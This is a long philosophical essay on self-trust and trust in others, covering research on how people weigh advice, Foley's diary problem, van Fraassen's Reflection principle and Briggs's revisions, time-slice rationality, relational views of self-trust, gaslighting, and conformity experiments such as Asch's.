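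In experiments in the late 1990s, Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found that people moved their judgements about 20 to 30 per cent of the way towards advice. In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people for the dates of historical events and also found that people gave their own estimates more weight than advice, which the researchers called egocentric discounting. A 2022 meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues combined well over a hundred data sets and found that people gave advice an average weight of just under 40 per cent.

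When the participant and the adviser are about equally accurate, as they are on average if researchers pair them at random, the best weight to give the advice is 50 per cent. An individual participant may have good reason to give it less, as an expert on the period would. But participants can't on average be more accurate than advisers drawn from the same group, so the group as a whole is mistaken to give advice less weight than that.

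One explanation for why people give their own estimates more weight than an adviser's is that they overrate their own ability. Yaniv and Kleinberger instead emphasised that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but usually don't know the adviser's. This gives some support to Enoch's description of disagreement from the inside, since participants may well be relying on their reasons and not on the thought that the estimate is theirs. But the habit also makes their estimates less accurate, because the adviser had reasons too, and participants who can't see them tend to treat them as weaker than their own.

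How much accuracy people lose depends on how they use the advice as well as on the average weight they give it. Suppose two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. If one of them moves halfway to the other's estimate, her expected squared error falls by 50 per cent. If she moves only 30 per cent of the way, it still falls by 42 per cent (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), so giving herself some extra weight does little harm. She gains nothing if she ignores the advice or replaces her own estimate with it. In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick reported that people often do one or the other instead of combining the estimates, and that most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

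This result counts against one use of Foley's and Zagzebski's rules. Under both, a person decides which of two opinions to trust, which is often a mistake when the question has a numerical answer. If the gardener thinks a tree needs two hours of shade a day and her friend thinks it needs six, she should try four unless one of them is a much better judge than the other.

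## Trusting one's own past and future beliefs

People disagree with their earlier and later selves as well as with their friends. In *Past Opinion and Current Opinion*, Foley (2001) imagines finding a diary in his attic that lists what he believed five years ago. Some entries surprise him because he had forgotten ever holding those opinions, and the diary doesn't record his reasons. He asks whether the entries give him any reason to change his mind now, and calls this the diary problem. He is in much the same position as the reader of Anonymous's list, except that he wrote the list himself.

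### Foley's extension of the argument

Foley applies both of his arguments about other people to a person's earlier and later selves. A woman's past beliefs shaped her present ones, because she kept many of them and used them to form the rest. So she can't trust what she believes now and also think she used to be wrong about most things. Her present beliefs will shape her future ones in the same way, so she should expect to go on being mostly right. The argument from similar minds applies more strongly to these selves than to strangers, since her memory and habits of reasoning are more like those she had five years ago than like anyone else's.

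Axel Gelfert's review of Foley's book in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy* finds the same three theses in Foley's treatment of other people, past selves and future selves. For a past self they are:

1. The credibility thesis: her past opinion on a question gives her a prima facie reason to hold it now.
2. The priority thesis: if she now has a contrary opinion, the conflict defeats that reason.
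3. The special reasons thesis: she should still defer to her past opinion if she has reason to think that she was better placed to judge then.

Suppose the diary gives a former neighbour's name as Hannah. If the woman has no idea what the name was, she should believe the diary. If she now thinks it was Anna, the priority thesis favours her present opinion, but she has a special reason to believe the diary because she was seeing the neighbour every day when she wrote the entry.

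The priority thesis seems to favour whichever belief she holds now, just as Foley's rule about disagreement seemed to favour whoever applied it. But when the disagreement is with herself, she can ask why her opinion changed. If she learned something, her present opinion deserves priority, even if she has forgotten what she learned. If her memory merely faded, the diary is the better source. She can often judge from the subject which is more likely, since people tend to gain knowledge about a field they work in and to lose it about what somebody said at dinner.

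### Where the parallel with other people fails

The gardener who disagrees with her friend about Japanese trees can ask for his reasons and give him hers, but nobody can question a past self this way. If the diary doesn't record her earlier reasons, she can't find out whether they were good, or whether she would have changed her mind if she had known what she knows now.

Gelfert worries instead that by modelling all trust on self-trust, Foley hides a difference in how we know people's opinions. A person usually remembers her own past opinions, but she learns about other people's mainly from what they say, and they may lie. Foley can reply that he has already set lying aside. Gelfert also grants that people deceive themselves, perhaps more often than they think, so their access to their own opinions isn't perfect either.

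Earlier and later selves also differ from strangers in how much they know. A woman has no general reason to expect a stranger to know more than she does about a question, but next year she will normally have her present evidence plus another year's worth. So when she defers to her future opinion, she is usually deferring to a better-informed judge. But she can't consult her future self, and has to predict what she will think.

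Finally, her own past agreement is weaker evidence than a stranger's. If the diary contains something she still believes, she has probably just kept the old belief, along with any mistakes in it, so finding the entry gives her almost no evidence that the belief is true.

### Forgotten evidence

People can't say how they learned most of what they know. Someone may believe that whales are mammals, or that an uncle once lived in Cardiff, without remembering how they found out. If a belief were justified only when the person could give reasons for it now, few of these beliefs would be justified.

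In a well-known 1999 example from Alvin Goldman, Sally reads in the science pages of a serious newspaper that broccoli is good for people. A year later she still believes it but has forgotten where she read it, and most people think her belief is still justified. Goldman then changes the story so that she read it in a tabloid she had no reason to trust. She can now recall the same things in both versions.

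Philosophers treat the case in two main ways. Some hold that memory preserves justification, so that it adds no new reasons for a belief but leaves it as justified or unjustified as it was when the person formed it. Sally's belief is then justified if it came from the serious newspaper and unjustified if it came from the tabloid. Goldberg relied on this view when he said that remembering a careless belief perfectly does not improve it.

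Others think that Sally should treat her past self as a witness who won't name her sources. Her reason for the belief is that she seems to have learned it somewhere, and that what she has learned this way is usually true. If she looked up 50 such facts and found that 45 were right, she should be about 90 per cent confident of the next one. On this view, it makes no difference whether she read it in the newspaper or the tabloid, because she can't tell which it was.

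One advantage of the witness view is that Sally can follow it, for the same reason that Ana could follow Roush's rule. However, it implies that forgetting can make a belief more reasonable. Sally had no good reason to believe the tabloid on the day she read it, and a year later she has one only because she has forgotten the source. Defenders can reply that a juror who never hears about a witness's convictions may reasonably believe him, and that Sally is now in the same position with respect to her past self. This seems right about what she should believe today, though she was still at fault for believing the tabloid.

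A more serious problem is that Sally can't treat all her memories as testimony at once. To know that 45 of the 50 facts were right, she has to remember the results, or remember that the list in her drawer records them. So the witness view can't replace basic reliance on memory, which is part of the self-trust that nobody can avoid or prove to be justified. The view works better as advice for when someone has reason to doubt a particular memory.

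The diary problem is one of these occasions. Memory has not preserved the beliefs recorded in the surprising entries, so it cannot keep them justified. If the entries give Foley any reason to believe them, it must be the kind of reason that a witness's testimony gives.

### Van Fraassen's Reflection principle

For future beliefs, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed an exact rule in 1984, which he called Reflection. It concerns a person's credence in a claim, meaning her confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If Cr₀ is her credence now, Cr₁ is her credence at some later time and x is a number, the rule is:

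Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = x) = x

Her present credence in A, on the supposition that her later credence in A will be x, should be x. Her present credence in A should therefore equal the average of the credences she might have later, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is.

Suppose a patient is 0.3 confident that she has a vitamin deficiency, and expects tomorrow's blood test to move her to either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal chance. Her average confidence after the test would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as now, so she satisfies the principle. Suppose 60 out of 200 patients like her have the deficiency. The test is positive for 100 patients, 50 of whom have it, and negative for the other 100, 10 of whom have it. The test sorts the 60 into two groups without changing their total, so the average stays the same.

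Now suppose that she is 0.3 confident today and certain that she will be 0.6 confident next year. If she expects good evidence to cause the change, she already knows that such evidence is coming, and she should be 0.6 confident now. She can consistently stay at 0.3 only if she expects something to distort her judgement.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with a betting argument. Suppose that people will buy or sell bets at prices that match their credences. Today the patient would accept £30 for a ticket that pays its holder £100 if she has the deficiency. Next year she would pay £60 for the same ticket. A bookmaker who buys it from her today and sells it back to her next year makes £30 whether or not she has the deficiency. The two bets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. With extra bets, the bookmaker can profit even if the patient isn't certain that her credence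 will rise.

### The drug, the forgotten dinner and the monks

In 1991 David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If a woman is certain that someone is about to give her the drug, Reflection requires her to be 0.99 confident now that she can fly. This requirement is clearly wrong, because taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly.

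William Talbott's example, from the same year, involves no irrationality. A man eating spaghetti expects to forget this dinner but to remember that he eats spaghetti about one evening in ten. So he knows that he will later be 0.1 confident that he had spaghetti tonight, a sensible estimate given what he will then know. Reflection requires him to be 0.1 confident while he is looking at his plate. Careful reasoning by a later self is therefore not enough to justify adopting its beliefs now, because that self may have lost evidence that the present self has.

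Frank Arntzenius describes a traveller who loses confidence in a belief even though he keeps the memory that supports it. Monks toss a coin to decide whether he goes to Shangri-la through the mountains or by sea. If he goes by sea, they will replace his memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. The coin sends him through the mountains, and on the way he can see where he is. But when he arrives, he is only 0.5 confident that he came that way, since he would remember mountains in either case. His memory is accurate, but he has a defeater for trusting it.

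In a later paper, van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens. He restated his case without relying on Dutch books. Green and Hitchcock (1994) had argued in *Reflections on reflection* that a proper interpretation of the Reflection principle leaves the status of the counterexamples open. They describe Rational Joe, who sometimes gives his evidence too much weight and sometimes too little, but expects these errors to cancel out, so he can follow Reflection without thinking himself infallible.

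Few people have Joe's reason for confidence. Briggs (2009) points out in *Distorted Reflection* that a person violates the principle merely by giving some probability to a mishap of the wrong kind, even if nothing actually goes wrong. It is hard to see how admitting that she is fallible could be a mistake.

### What it means to expect to learn

Briggs repairs the principle by restricting it to people who expect to learn. To learn something in this sense, a person must conditionalize, which means that when she finds out that E is true, she adopts the credence in A that she already had on the supposition that E. Under Briggs's Qualified Reflection, she must follow van Fraassen's rule if she is certain that:

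1. she will conditionalize on whatever evidence she gets, and
2. that evidence will be true.

With some idealising assumptions, such as that she knows her own credences, the rule then follows from the laws of probability. If she expects to conditionalize, and to do so on true evidence, a later credence of 0.5 indicates that she will have learned something that makes the claim 0.5 likely by her current credences. The diner fails the first condition because he expects to lose evidence, and the traveller fails it because he expects to doubt a memory that he now knows to be right. The woman facing the drug fails the first condition if the drug will damage her reasoning, and the second if it will give her false evidence.

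Since almost nobody can be certain of either condition, Briggs adds a version for everyone else, called Distorted Reflection:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which she expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will support. Briggs applies this to an example of Patrick Maher's. A woman is 90 per cent sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and she knows that he will fully persuade her of whatever he says. If she supposes that she will become certain of heads, the original principle requires her to be certain of heads on that supposition. But there is a 10 per cent chance that Persi will be guessing, and half of his guesses will be wrong. So D is 0.05, and on that supposition she should be 0.95 confident of heads.

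If nothing the woman facing the drug might learn could justify believing she can fly, D cancels the whole effect and her credence doesn't change. Briggs also considers a version in which a voice from the clouds might announce that she can fly, which would justify a credence of 0.99. If she thought the announcement and the drug equally unlikely and unconnected, then learning that she would become convinced should make her about 50 per cent confident that she can fly, since either could be the cause.

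The patient's credence is 0.3 now and she is certain it will be 0.6 next year, so D has to be 0.3, and she must think the whole rise will be distortion. If she thinks good evidence will produce half the rise, her credence should be 0.45 now.

Distorted Reflection is a theorem, as Briggs acknowledges, and D depends on the patient's own present credences, so whatever she now believes will satisfy the equation. If she wants to stay at 0.3, she can always call the expected rise a distortion. The equation shows what she is committed to, but she still needs evidence that the distortion will happen, such as knowing about the drug or remembering that she has been talked into the same belief every Christmas and dropped it by February. People who expect to be more worried about AI in a few years need the same sort of evidence before they discount the change.

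Someone can expect to learn and also expect her confidence to move in a particular direction. Suppose a woman is 0.3 confident that there are mice in her loft, and sets up a camera for one night. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will see a mouse and become certain, and a 90 per cent chance that she will see nothing and drop to about 0.22. She will probably be less confident in the morning, but the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is still 0.3 because the less likely change is much bigger. If she expects to learn, she can't also expect that average to differ from her current confidence.

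Luc Bovens's example of a scientist tests this condition. She has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists at small universities come to doubt such discoveries, with good reason, within three months. Bovens thinks she should stand by her hypothesis, since expecting contrary evidence is different from having it. Briggs answers that if the scientist expects true evidence that isn't misleading, she should lower her credence now. Briggs seems to be right, because the scientist already has evidence in the record of other people's failed discoveries.

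The hardest cases involve a change of standards. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is deciding whether to take a doctorate at a university where the professors think people may choose what to believe. She expects that if she goes, she will become 0.9 confident that God exists. If she thinks the course will make her worse at judging evidence, she can ignore the prediction. If she thinks it will teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, then even before she enrols she should be 0.9 confident that God exists, on the supposition that she will become so. Like the woman in the sect, she can decide which is true only by the standards she has now.

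The bookmaker can still take money from people who rightly violate the original principle. Briggs explains this by separating incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because her beliefs can't both be true. Someone who believes that she holds both beliefs is self-doubting. She must be wrong about something, but she may have excellent evidence that she is confused. The bets against a woman who expects to take LSQ exploit self-doubt, because they depend on her coming to have the credence she fears. If she is right to fear it, the guaranteed loss doesn't show that her present beliefs are at fault.

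### Whether earlier and later selves deserve special treatment

Christensen drew the broader conclusion from the drug example that a person's beliefs at different times don't have to fit together, any more than two people's beliefs do. Suppose a couple share a bank account, and the wife is 0.3 confident of something while her husband is 0.6 confident. The bookmaker can buy the ticket from her for £30 and sell it to him for £60, so the couple are certain to lose £30, yet nobody concludes that spouses have to agree. Christensen (2000) later discussed conservatism, the view that believing something now gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it. He noted that conditionalization also seems to give value to keeping one's beliefs stable.

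Hedden proposes a general theory along these lines in *Time-slice rationality*. He holds that, in judging whether someone is rational, the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, divides the view into two claims. The first, Synchronicity, is that all requirements of rationality concern a single time. The second, Impartiality, is that a person's beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. Both conditionalization and Reflection conflict with the view because they give a person's own earlier or later credences a special role.

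Hedden's first motive is a moderate internalism, roughly the idea that what a person should believe now depends on what is in her mind now. His second comes from puzzles about personal identity, such as Parfit's case in which two people wake up with one man's memories. Under Reflection, the man should defer to his later self, but it is unclear which of the two, if either, that is. He could reasonably treat both as well-informed people who know what he knows, without deciding who they are.

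Foley already agrees with much of this, since he applies the same theses to other people as to past and future selves. The diary then deserves as much weight as a list by a stranger with the same abilities and knowledge as the diarist. A woman can be impartial and still reasonably trust her past self more than Anonymous, because she usually knows far more about how her past self formed opinions.

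An obvious objection to Hedden is that a man who believes one theory on Monday and its rival on Tuesday, with no new evidence, seems irrational in a way that two colleagues who hold the two theories don't. Hedden can reply that if the evidence supports only one of the theories, the man was simply wrong on one of the days. This reply fails if the evidence allows more than one reasonable opinion, because the man may then have been reasonable on both days. If the switch was still a mistake, only a rule about how beliefs should fit together over time can explain why. So the dispute depends partly on whether the same evidence can support two opposite opinions equally well.

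Briggs argues against Christensen that people need to cohere with themselves to draw inferences and make plans, and that someone who thinks well will agree with her earlier self more than strangers agree with each other. Briggs therefore keeps the requirement to conditionalize, and thinks that the Dutch book against people who violate it reveals real incoherence. But *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* shows that this argument requires the different things a person might learn to exclude one another. If she might learn only that a playing card is red, or only that it is an ace, a bookmaker can make a sure profit from her even if she always conditionalizes.

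The traditional requirement also seems too strict about memory. *Don't Stop Believing* describes it as keeping old certainties and conditioning on new evidence, so the man who forgets that he ate spaghetti violates it, though few people would call him irrational. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree with Christensen that there is no general pressure to cohere over time, but argue that there is in particular cases.

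Planning may be one of these cases. A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the example of a student who wants a degree. She has to choose a subject and stick to it for years, which she can't do if she starts again from nothing every morning. Hedden could reply that she should keep going each day because of the reasons she has that day, including the courses she has already passed. He could say the same about a builder who takes over from a colleague halfway through a job.

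Reasoning is a harder case for Hedden because it also takes time. A mathematician who proves a lemma on Monday and uses it on Tuesday without rechecking the proof relies on her earlier self. She would do the same with a lemma from an equally careful colleague, so this fits Hedden's view. But she can refuse to use any colleague's lemma and still prove something herself. If she refused to rely on any of her own earlier conclusions, she could not finish even a short proof, because by the last line she would have to prove the first one again.

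## How other people build up and damage self-trust

Several feminist philosophers think that Foley and Zagzebski, by starting from self-trust, neglect where it comes from. On these critics' relational view, people develop and keep self-trust largely because others believe them, consult them and take their opinions seriously, and can lose it when others stop. For example, a mathematician has to rely on herself to finish a proof, but whether she attempts a hard one may depend on how her teachers treated her.

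### How treatment by others shapes self-trust

Govier (1993), in *Self-Trust, Autonomy, and Self-Esteem*, says that trusting oneself is much like trusting a friend. A person who trusts herself thinks well of her own motives and competence, is willing to depend on herself, and accepts the risk of disappointment. Govier holds that a person can have too much self-trust but needs a core of it to run her own life.

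In *Self-Trust and Reproductive Autonomy*, McLeod (1999) describes how a patient can lose that core of self-trust. Lee, a nurse and counsellor, entered an infertility programme sure of how much she was willing to go through. She never knew who would examine her next, and when she spoke up about what she needed, the staff labelled her a problem. Because of a past trauma, she asked a doctor how many people would be in the operating room. He told her three, but she counted eight. When she looked to him for help, he defended the staff. She begged the anaesthetist to put her under, and later wished she had got up and left.

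McLeod defines self-trust as optimism that one is competent in some area and will act with moral integrity in it, meaning that one will live up to one's own commitments. Lee could still count the people in the room, but she could no longer trust herself to act on what mattered to her. McLeod also reports a randomised trial by Lynda Rajan and Ann Oakley, in which some women who had lost a pregnancy and were pregnant again could talk regularly to a midwife. These women had appreciably better emotional health than those without this support. The trial is only indirect evidence for the relational view, since emotional health isn't the same as self-trust.

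Karen Jones explains why self-distrust can persist without evidence to support it. In her *Response to Nancy Daukas* (2012), she treats self-trust as an attitude of optimism about one's competence in a particular area, and this attitude is partly a feeling. She compares self-distrust to the phobia of a woman who fears a toothless, arthritic dog even though she judges it harmless. Someone who distrusts herself keeps noticing how she might be wrong. She hesitates to assert things, discounts her own view when others disagree, and keeps rechecking her competence. She may do this even if she believes she is competent, and reviewing her prizes won't cure her. Jones thinks relations of dominance and subordination produce both too much and too little self-trust, and that people can correct either only by slowly changing their habits.

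Other people can also improve how well self-trust matches ability. Jones (2021) points out in *From Group Scaffolded Individual Self-Trust to Group Self-Trust* that people who know others will rely on their contributions tend to take more care over them. If others then build on what they say, or criticise it in a way that takes it seriously, their confidence and reliability grow together. But the same support can strengthen a bad judge. Jones borrows Nadja El Kassar's example of a misogynist who finds people online who agree with him and learns better ways to resist evidence against his views.

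### Which trust comes first

As an account of what causes self-trust, the relational view adds to Foley's account without contradicting it. His argument from shared influence already assumes that people got most of their beliefs from others, and he can accept that they got their confidence from others too. A woman may have learned to trust her memory because her parents believed her. Now that she trusts it, consistency may still require her to give some trust to other people's memories that are like hers.

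Govier and McLeod reverse Foley's order when they explain what self-trust is, treating trust between two people as the standard case and self-trust as an extension of it. This is compatible with Foley's claim about reasons, since we can learn what "trust" means from one case and still use another as a premise. They differ from him more over what a person trusts in herself, because they include her motives as well as the faculties that Foley's arguments concern. A stranger's similar eyes and memory give her no reason to think that his motives are like hers, so the argument from similar minds doesn't extend to this part of self-trust.

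Jones disagrees with Foley about what his arguments can achieve. A woman might accept that she is mostly reliable, that others are like her, and that she should therefore trust them, and still feel no trust in herself or anyone else. Foley can say that she ought to trust them, but on Jones's account, accepting his argument may not change how she reacts when someone contradicts her.

The relational view creates the most trouble for Foley over how much trust people owe one another. If trust in others derives from self-trust, people who trust themselves less should also trust others less. But belittled people often distrust themselves and defer to those who belittled them. Foley can call this inconsistent, or say that they have a special reason to think the others better judges, but he can't explain their trust in others by their self-trust. His argument also demands the most trust in others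 from people who have learned to think highly of their own minds, who may be the least inclined to give it.

Other people influence how confident Lee is in the beliefs she forms using her faculties, and whether she acts on those beliefs. They don't affect the reliance on one's faculties that nobody can avoid. Lee relied on her eyes even at her lowest point.

### What gaslighting is

Some people damage another person's self-trust deliberately. The word "gaslighting" comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light* and the 1944 film of it. In the film, Gregory has murdered Paula's aunt and marries Paula to search the aunt's house for her jewels. He goes out in the evenings and secretly returns to the attic. When he lights the gas there, the lights in the rest of the house dim, and Paula hears footsteps overhead. He tells her she is imagining things. He also hides objects and persuades her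 that she moved them and forgot.

Gaslighting, roughly, is using someone's trust in the speaker, or the speaker's importance to her, to lead her to distrust her own perception, memory or judgement without good grounds. Suppose Paula can't find a brooch. If Gregory has sold it and says he hasn't seen it, he is lying, but only about the brooch. If he honestly remembers her putting it in a drawer and she remembers putting it in her bag, they disagree. If he shows her letters about three appointments she has missed this month and suggests that she see a doctor, he is correcting her honestly. But if he hides the brooch and tells her that she can't be trusted to remember anything anymore, he is gaslighting her.

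In a 2014 paper, Kate Abramson argued that the gaslighter wants to destroy the possibility of disagreement by leaving the other person no standpoint from which to disagree. On her account, he does this by manipulation, demanding that the victim see things his way and backing the demand with open or implied threats, such as the loss of his love. Her 2024 book *On Gaslighting* develops this into an account of gaslighting as a distinctive moral wrong. One of her examples is the film *Pat and Mike*, in which Pat, a golfer, narrowly loses a tournament and her fiancé suggests that she has worked long enough and should marry him sooner. When she says she needs time to think it over, he tells her not to "think it under" and opens his newspaper.

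Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, accepts much of this but thinks Abramson neglects the victim's reasons for belief. Anyone who tells a woman that she fails to see a situation properly claims, at least tacitly, to see it better. Gregory also gives Paula faked evidence. If she stopped finding him credible, he might still control what she did, but he couldn't change her opinion of herself. Spear therefore describes gaslighting as a disagreement about whether the victim's faculties are reliable, between her and someone she regards as a peer or a better judge.

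Spear is right that Paula must find Gregory credible to believe that her memory is failing. But if Jones is right about self-trust, Gregory can damage Paula's without changing her beliefs. A woman may think her husband's sneers are unfair and still start to hesitate before she speaks. This supports Abramson's view that manipulation alone can damage self-trust.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a gaslighter has to intend the damage. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini thinks not. In *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence* (2025), he restates the conditions he proposed in 2023, under which A gaslights B by telling her that p if:

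1. A intentionally communicates p to B.
2. B knows, and A is in a position to know, that if p is true, B has good reason to think she lacks basic competence in some area.
3. A doesn't correctly and with adequate justification believe either p or that B lacks this competence.
4. B gives A's word significant weight.

Under these conditions, B must either believe A and doubt herself or reject what he says and face what that means for their relationship. Scott Hill objected with a case in which a philosopher's peers tell her that women can't do advanced statistics, so she must have misread the evidence that people discriminate against her. They are gaslighting her, but advanced statistics isn't a basic competence. Kirk-Giannini responded by deleting the word "basic" from his conditions. He argues that ordinary disagreements between experts still don't count as gaslighting, because even a good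 palaeontologist can be wrong about the dinosaurs, so one error is little evidence that she is incompetent.

His conditions still seem too broad. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two patients' results, and a careful doctor tells a healthy woman that she has dementia. She believes him, and the diagnosis gives her reason to distrust her memory. The doctor meets all four conditions, but few people would say that he gaslit her. Stark, in *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, describes two tactics that he doesn't use: dodging the evidence that supports the victim's account, and attributing her account to some defect in her mind or character. A doctor who offered to repeat the test would be looking for evidence that might support the woman's account, and that seems a better way to tell him from Gregory than whether his diagnosis is true.

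### How Paula comes to agree

The consistency arguments don't protect Paula, and at several points they help Gregory:

1. Paula trusts Gregory by default because his mind is like hers, and his apparent care and good sense give her further reason to trust him.
2. He tells her that she is tired and becoming forgetful. People do become forgetful, and she gives his opinion some weight.
3. He takes a brooch from her bag and then asks to see it. It is missing, as he says, and she can't explain why.
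4. She concludes that she sometimes loses things. The next time they disagree about something in the house, she regards him as the better judge and gives way.
5. She counts each time she gives way as another mistake of hers, so her record gets worse and she gives way more easily.
6. When the lights dim, she remembers this record and concludes that she is imagining it.

In the fifth step, Paula makes the same mistake Roxanne made with the petrol gauge. She thinks she is checking her memory against what happened, but she is mostly checking it against what Gregory tells her.

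Repeated contradiction can quickly undermine a person's trust in her own memory. Suppose Paula thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her memory is failing, which would make her right about household matters only half the time. If it is sound, she thinks she and Gregory are each right 95 per cent of the time, independently. She should then expect them to disagree on a yes-or-no question 9.5 per cent of the time if her memory is sound and 50 per cent if it is failing. If he contradicts her on the first question, she should think it 37 per cent likely that her memory is failing. The likelihood rises to about 75 per cent after a second contradiction and 94 per cent after a third.

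The result depends on Gregory's earlier suggestion that Paula, not he, might be forgetful. If she had thought that each of them had a 10 per cent chance of having a failing memory, three contradictions would have left her equally suspicious of both. The result also depends on her ignoring the possibility that Gregory is lying, and he relies on her doing so. Foley likewise sets lying aside when he argues for trust in other people's beliefs.

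Suppose she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Gregory is lying and a 10 per cent chance that her memory is failing. If her memory were failing, she would expect him to contradict her half the time. If a liar would contradict her nine times in ten, four contradictions in a row make lying slightly the more likely explanation. But if Gregory is a patient liar who contradicts her only half the time, his behaviour fits both explanations equally well, and the odds stay at ten to one in favour of a failing memory, however long she lives with him.

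Reflection may not help Paula either. By Foley's standard, she should ask whether her opinions survive her own criticism, but she now criticizes them believing that she forgets things. By Zagzebski's standard, she may judge conscientiously that she will do better by believing Gregory than by relying on herself. Agreeing with him also ends their conflict, so her beliefs may seem to her to fit together again. Jones notes that people who ask whether they are reliable often answer the easier question of how confident they feel. Paula feels unsure, so reflection confirms the doubt that Gregory caused.

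### Defeaters, witnesses and plain perception

One reply is that Gregory's behaviour gives Paula a defeater for trusting him. Spear argues that a person should accept that her judgement is unreliable in general only for reasons that bear on whether this is true, so Pat shouldn't accept it to save her engagement. This rule helps against threats, but Gregory gives Paula what look like good reasons. Spear accepts that a skilled enough gaslighter can make it reasonable for his victim to distrust herself, given her evidence. He adds, following Pasnau, that the value of self-trust might still entitle her to resist. But as with the gardener's trees, that value is not evidence that she is right.

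If Gregory attacks all of Paula's faculties, she has a better reply, because doubting all of them would also undercut her reasons for believing him. A careful gaslighter will avoid giving her that reply by attacking only her memory for household objects, without disturbing her good opinion of him.

Other witnesses help more. If Paula's memory is sound and Gregory is lying, an honest witness who is right 95 per cent of the time will support her in about 90 per cent of their disputes. If her memory is failing and Gregory is honest, the witness will support her in only about 10 per cent. One supporting witness therefore moves the odds from ten to one against her to about even, and another, in a separate dispute, moves them to about nine to one that Gregory is lying.

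Gregory must therefore keep Paula away from such witnesses or use them. *Gaslighting by Crowd* (Adkins 2019) uses the film to argue that gaslighting depends on reinforcement from other people, especially in public settings such as workplaces. The people who reinforce it may be honest. When a picture vanishes from the wall, the servants truthfully deny having moved it, so Paula seems to be the only person who could have done it. *Post-Truth Politics and Collective Gaslighting* (Rietdijk 2021) applies the idea to whole populations in politics, where many apparent witnesses may be repeating a single source.

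Paula could also stand firm about what she plainly sees. Kirk-Giannini notes that even good mathematicians make mistakes in hard calculations, but people with normal sight hardly ever mistake a large yellow vase in good light for a blue one. Paula should therefore be slow to believe that she was wrong about the lights. But if Gregory convinced her that she was wrong even once, she would have strong evidence that something was the matter with her. This is why denying what someone plainly sees is such an effective way to gaslight them.

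She has another reason to stand firm about the lights. They dim when Gregory is out, so by his own account he wasn't there to see them. She is better placed to judge than he is, so by Foley's rule she shouldn't defer to him. She doesn't have this advantage with the brooch, because she doesn't claim to have seen what happened to it.

Paula could protect herself more thoroughly from manipulation by ignoring anyone who questioned her faculties, but she would then also lose honest criticism, such as a friend's warning about early signs of dementia. Hinchman and Westlund (2023), in *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, argue that people need to be open to correction to govern themselves, and that manipulators can exploit this openness. If Paula stays open to correction, she can still ask for a second opinion.

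### What experiments and surveys have found

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested how firmly people hold to what they plainly see. He asked students, in groups of about eight, to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of each group were working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. The 123 real participants answered wrongly about 37 per cent of the time on those rounds, compared with less than 1 per cent for people judging alone. About a quarter of the participants never gave the group's wrong answer. When one other person in the group answered correctly, errors fell by roughly three-quarters.

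In 2023 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader reported a replication of Asch's line-judging experiment with 210 students, each in a group with five actors. The students' error rate was 33 per cent, and it fell to 25 per cent when they were paid for correct answers. When the groups judged political statements instead of lines, the students went along with the actors 38 per cent of the time.

People who give a group's wrong answer aloud may still trust their own eyes. The effect of payment suggests that some participants knew the right answer and gave the wrong one to avoid standing out. Asch also found such people in his interviews, but he reported that most of those who gave in had decided that their own perception must be wrong.

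The experiments also don't show that giving in was unreasonable. If seven people each had a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a line, independently, all seven would misjudge it about once in 100 trillion rounds. A participant who took the others to be honest and independent should have concluded that his own eyes were at fault. The consistency arguments support this conclusion, since the others' eyes are like his. To stand firm, he had to think that the group might have agreed for some other reason, as Paula has to with Gregory.

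An experiment by Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel in 1996 comes closer to gaslighting. They asked 75 students to type letters that another person read aloud, and warned them not to touch a certain key because it would crash the computer. The computer then crashed by itself, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. Sixty-nine per cent signed a confession, 28 per cent told someone else afterwards that they had done it, as if they believed it, and 9 per cent invented details. Among students who had typed quickly and heard a false witness say she saw them press the key, 65 per cent seemed to believe they had done it. None of those who had typed slowly and heard no witness did. People often press a key without noticing, so the students could accept the accusation without doubting anything they had plainly seen. The experiment shows that people readily accept a false account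 of a small mistake, but it didn't test how they respond to years of accusations from someone they love.

Recent research on gaslighting relies mostly on victims' accounts. In 2023 Willis Klein and colleagues analysed descriptions by 65 people who said that a romantic partner had gaslit them. Many reported that the partner had first showered them with affection and later isolated them from others. They described a weaker sense of self and more distrust of other people, and those who recovered usually did so after leaving, often with the help of other relationships. These accounts fit the relational view. Foley would expect the distrust of others if self-trust supports trust in others, but the betrayal would explain it just as well. The study had no comparison group and relied on memories from one side of each relationship, so it can't show how common gaslighting is or how much of the harm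 gaslighting caused.

### Warranted doubt and damage

Jones's (2021) standard is that self-trust should roughly match competence. Suppose a woman's memory for appointments has declined from 95 to 80 per cent accuracy, and her husband's complaints lower her trust in it from 95 to 50 per cent. By this standard, she was right to lose the first 15 points of trust, but the other 30 are damage, even if every complaint was sincere. If her husband cruelly but correctly tells her that she is right 80 per cent of the time, she should believe him, though his cruelty may be a good reason to leave him.

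Tanesini similarly distinguishes the confident optimism of healthy self-trust from arrogant, timid and servile forms. Self-trust no longer matches competence in a surgeon who never reconsiders a diagnosis, or in a patient who gives up a correct one because the surgeon frowned.

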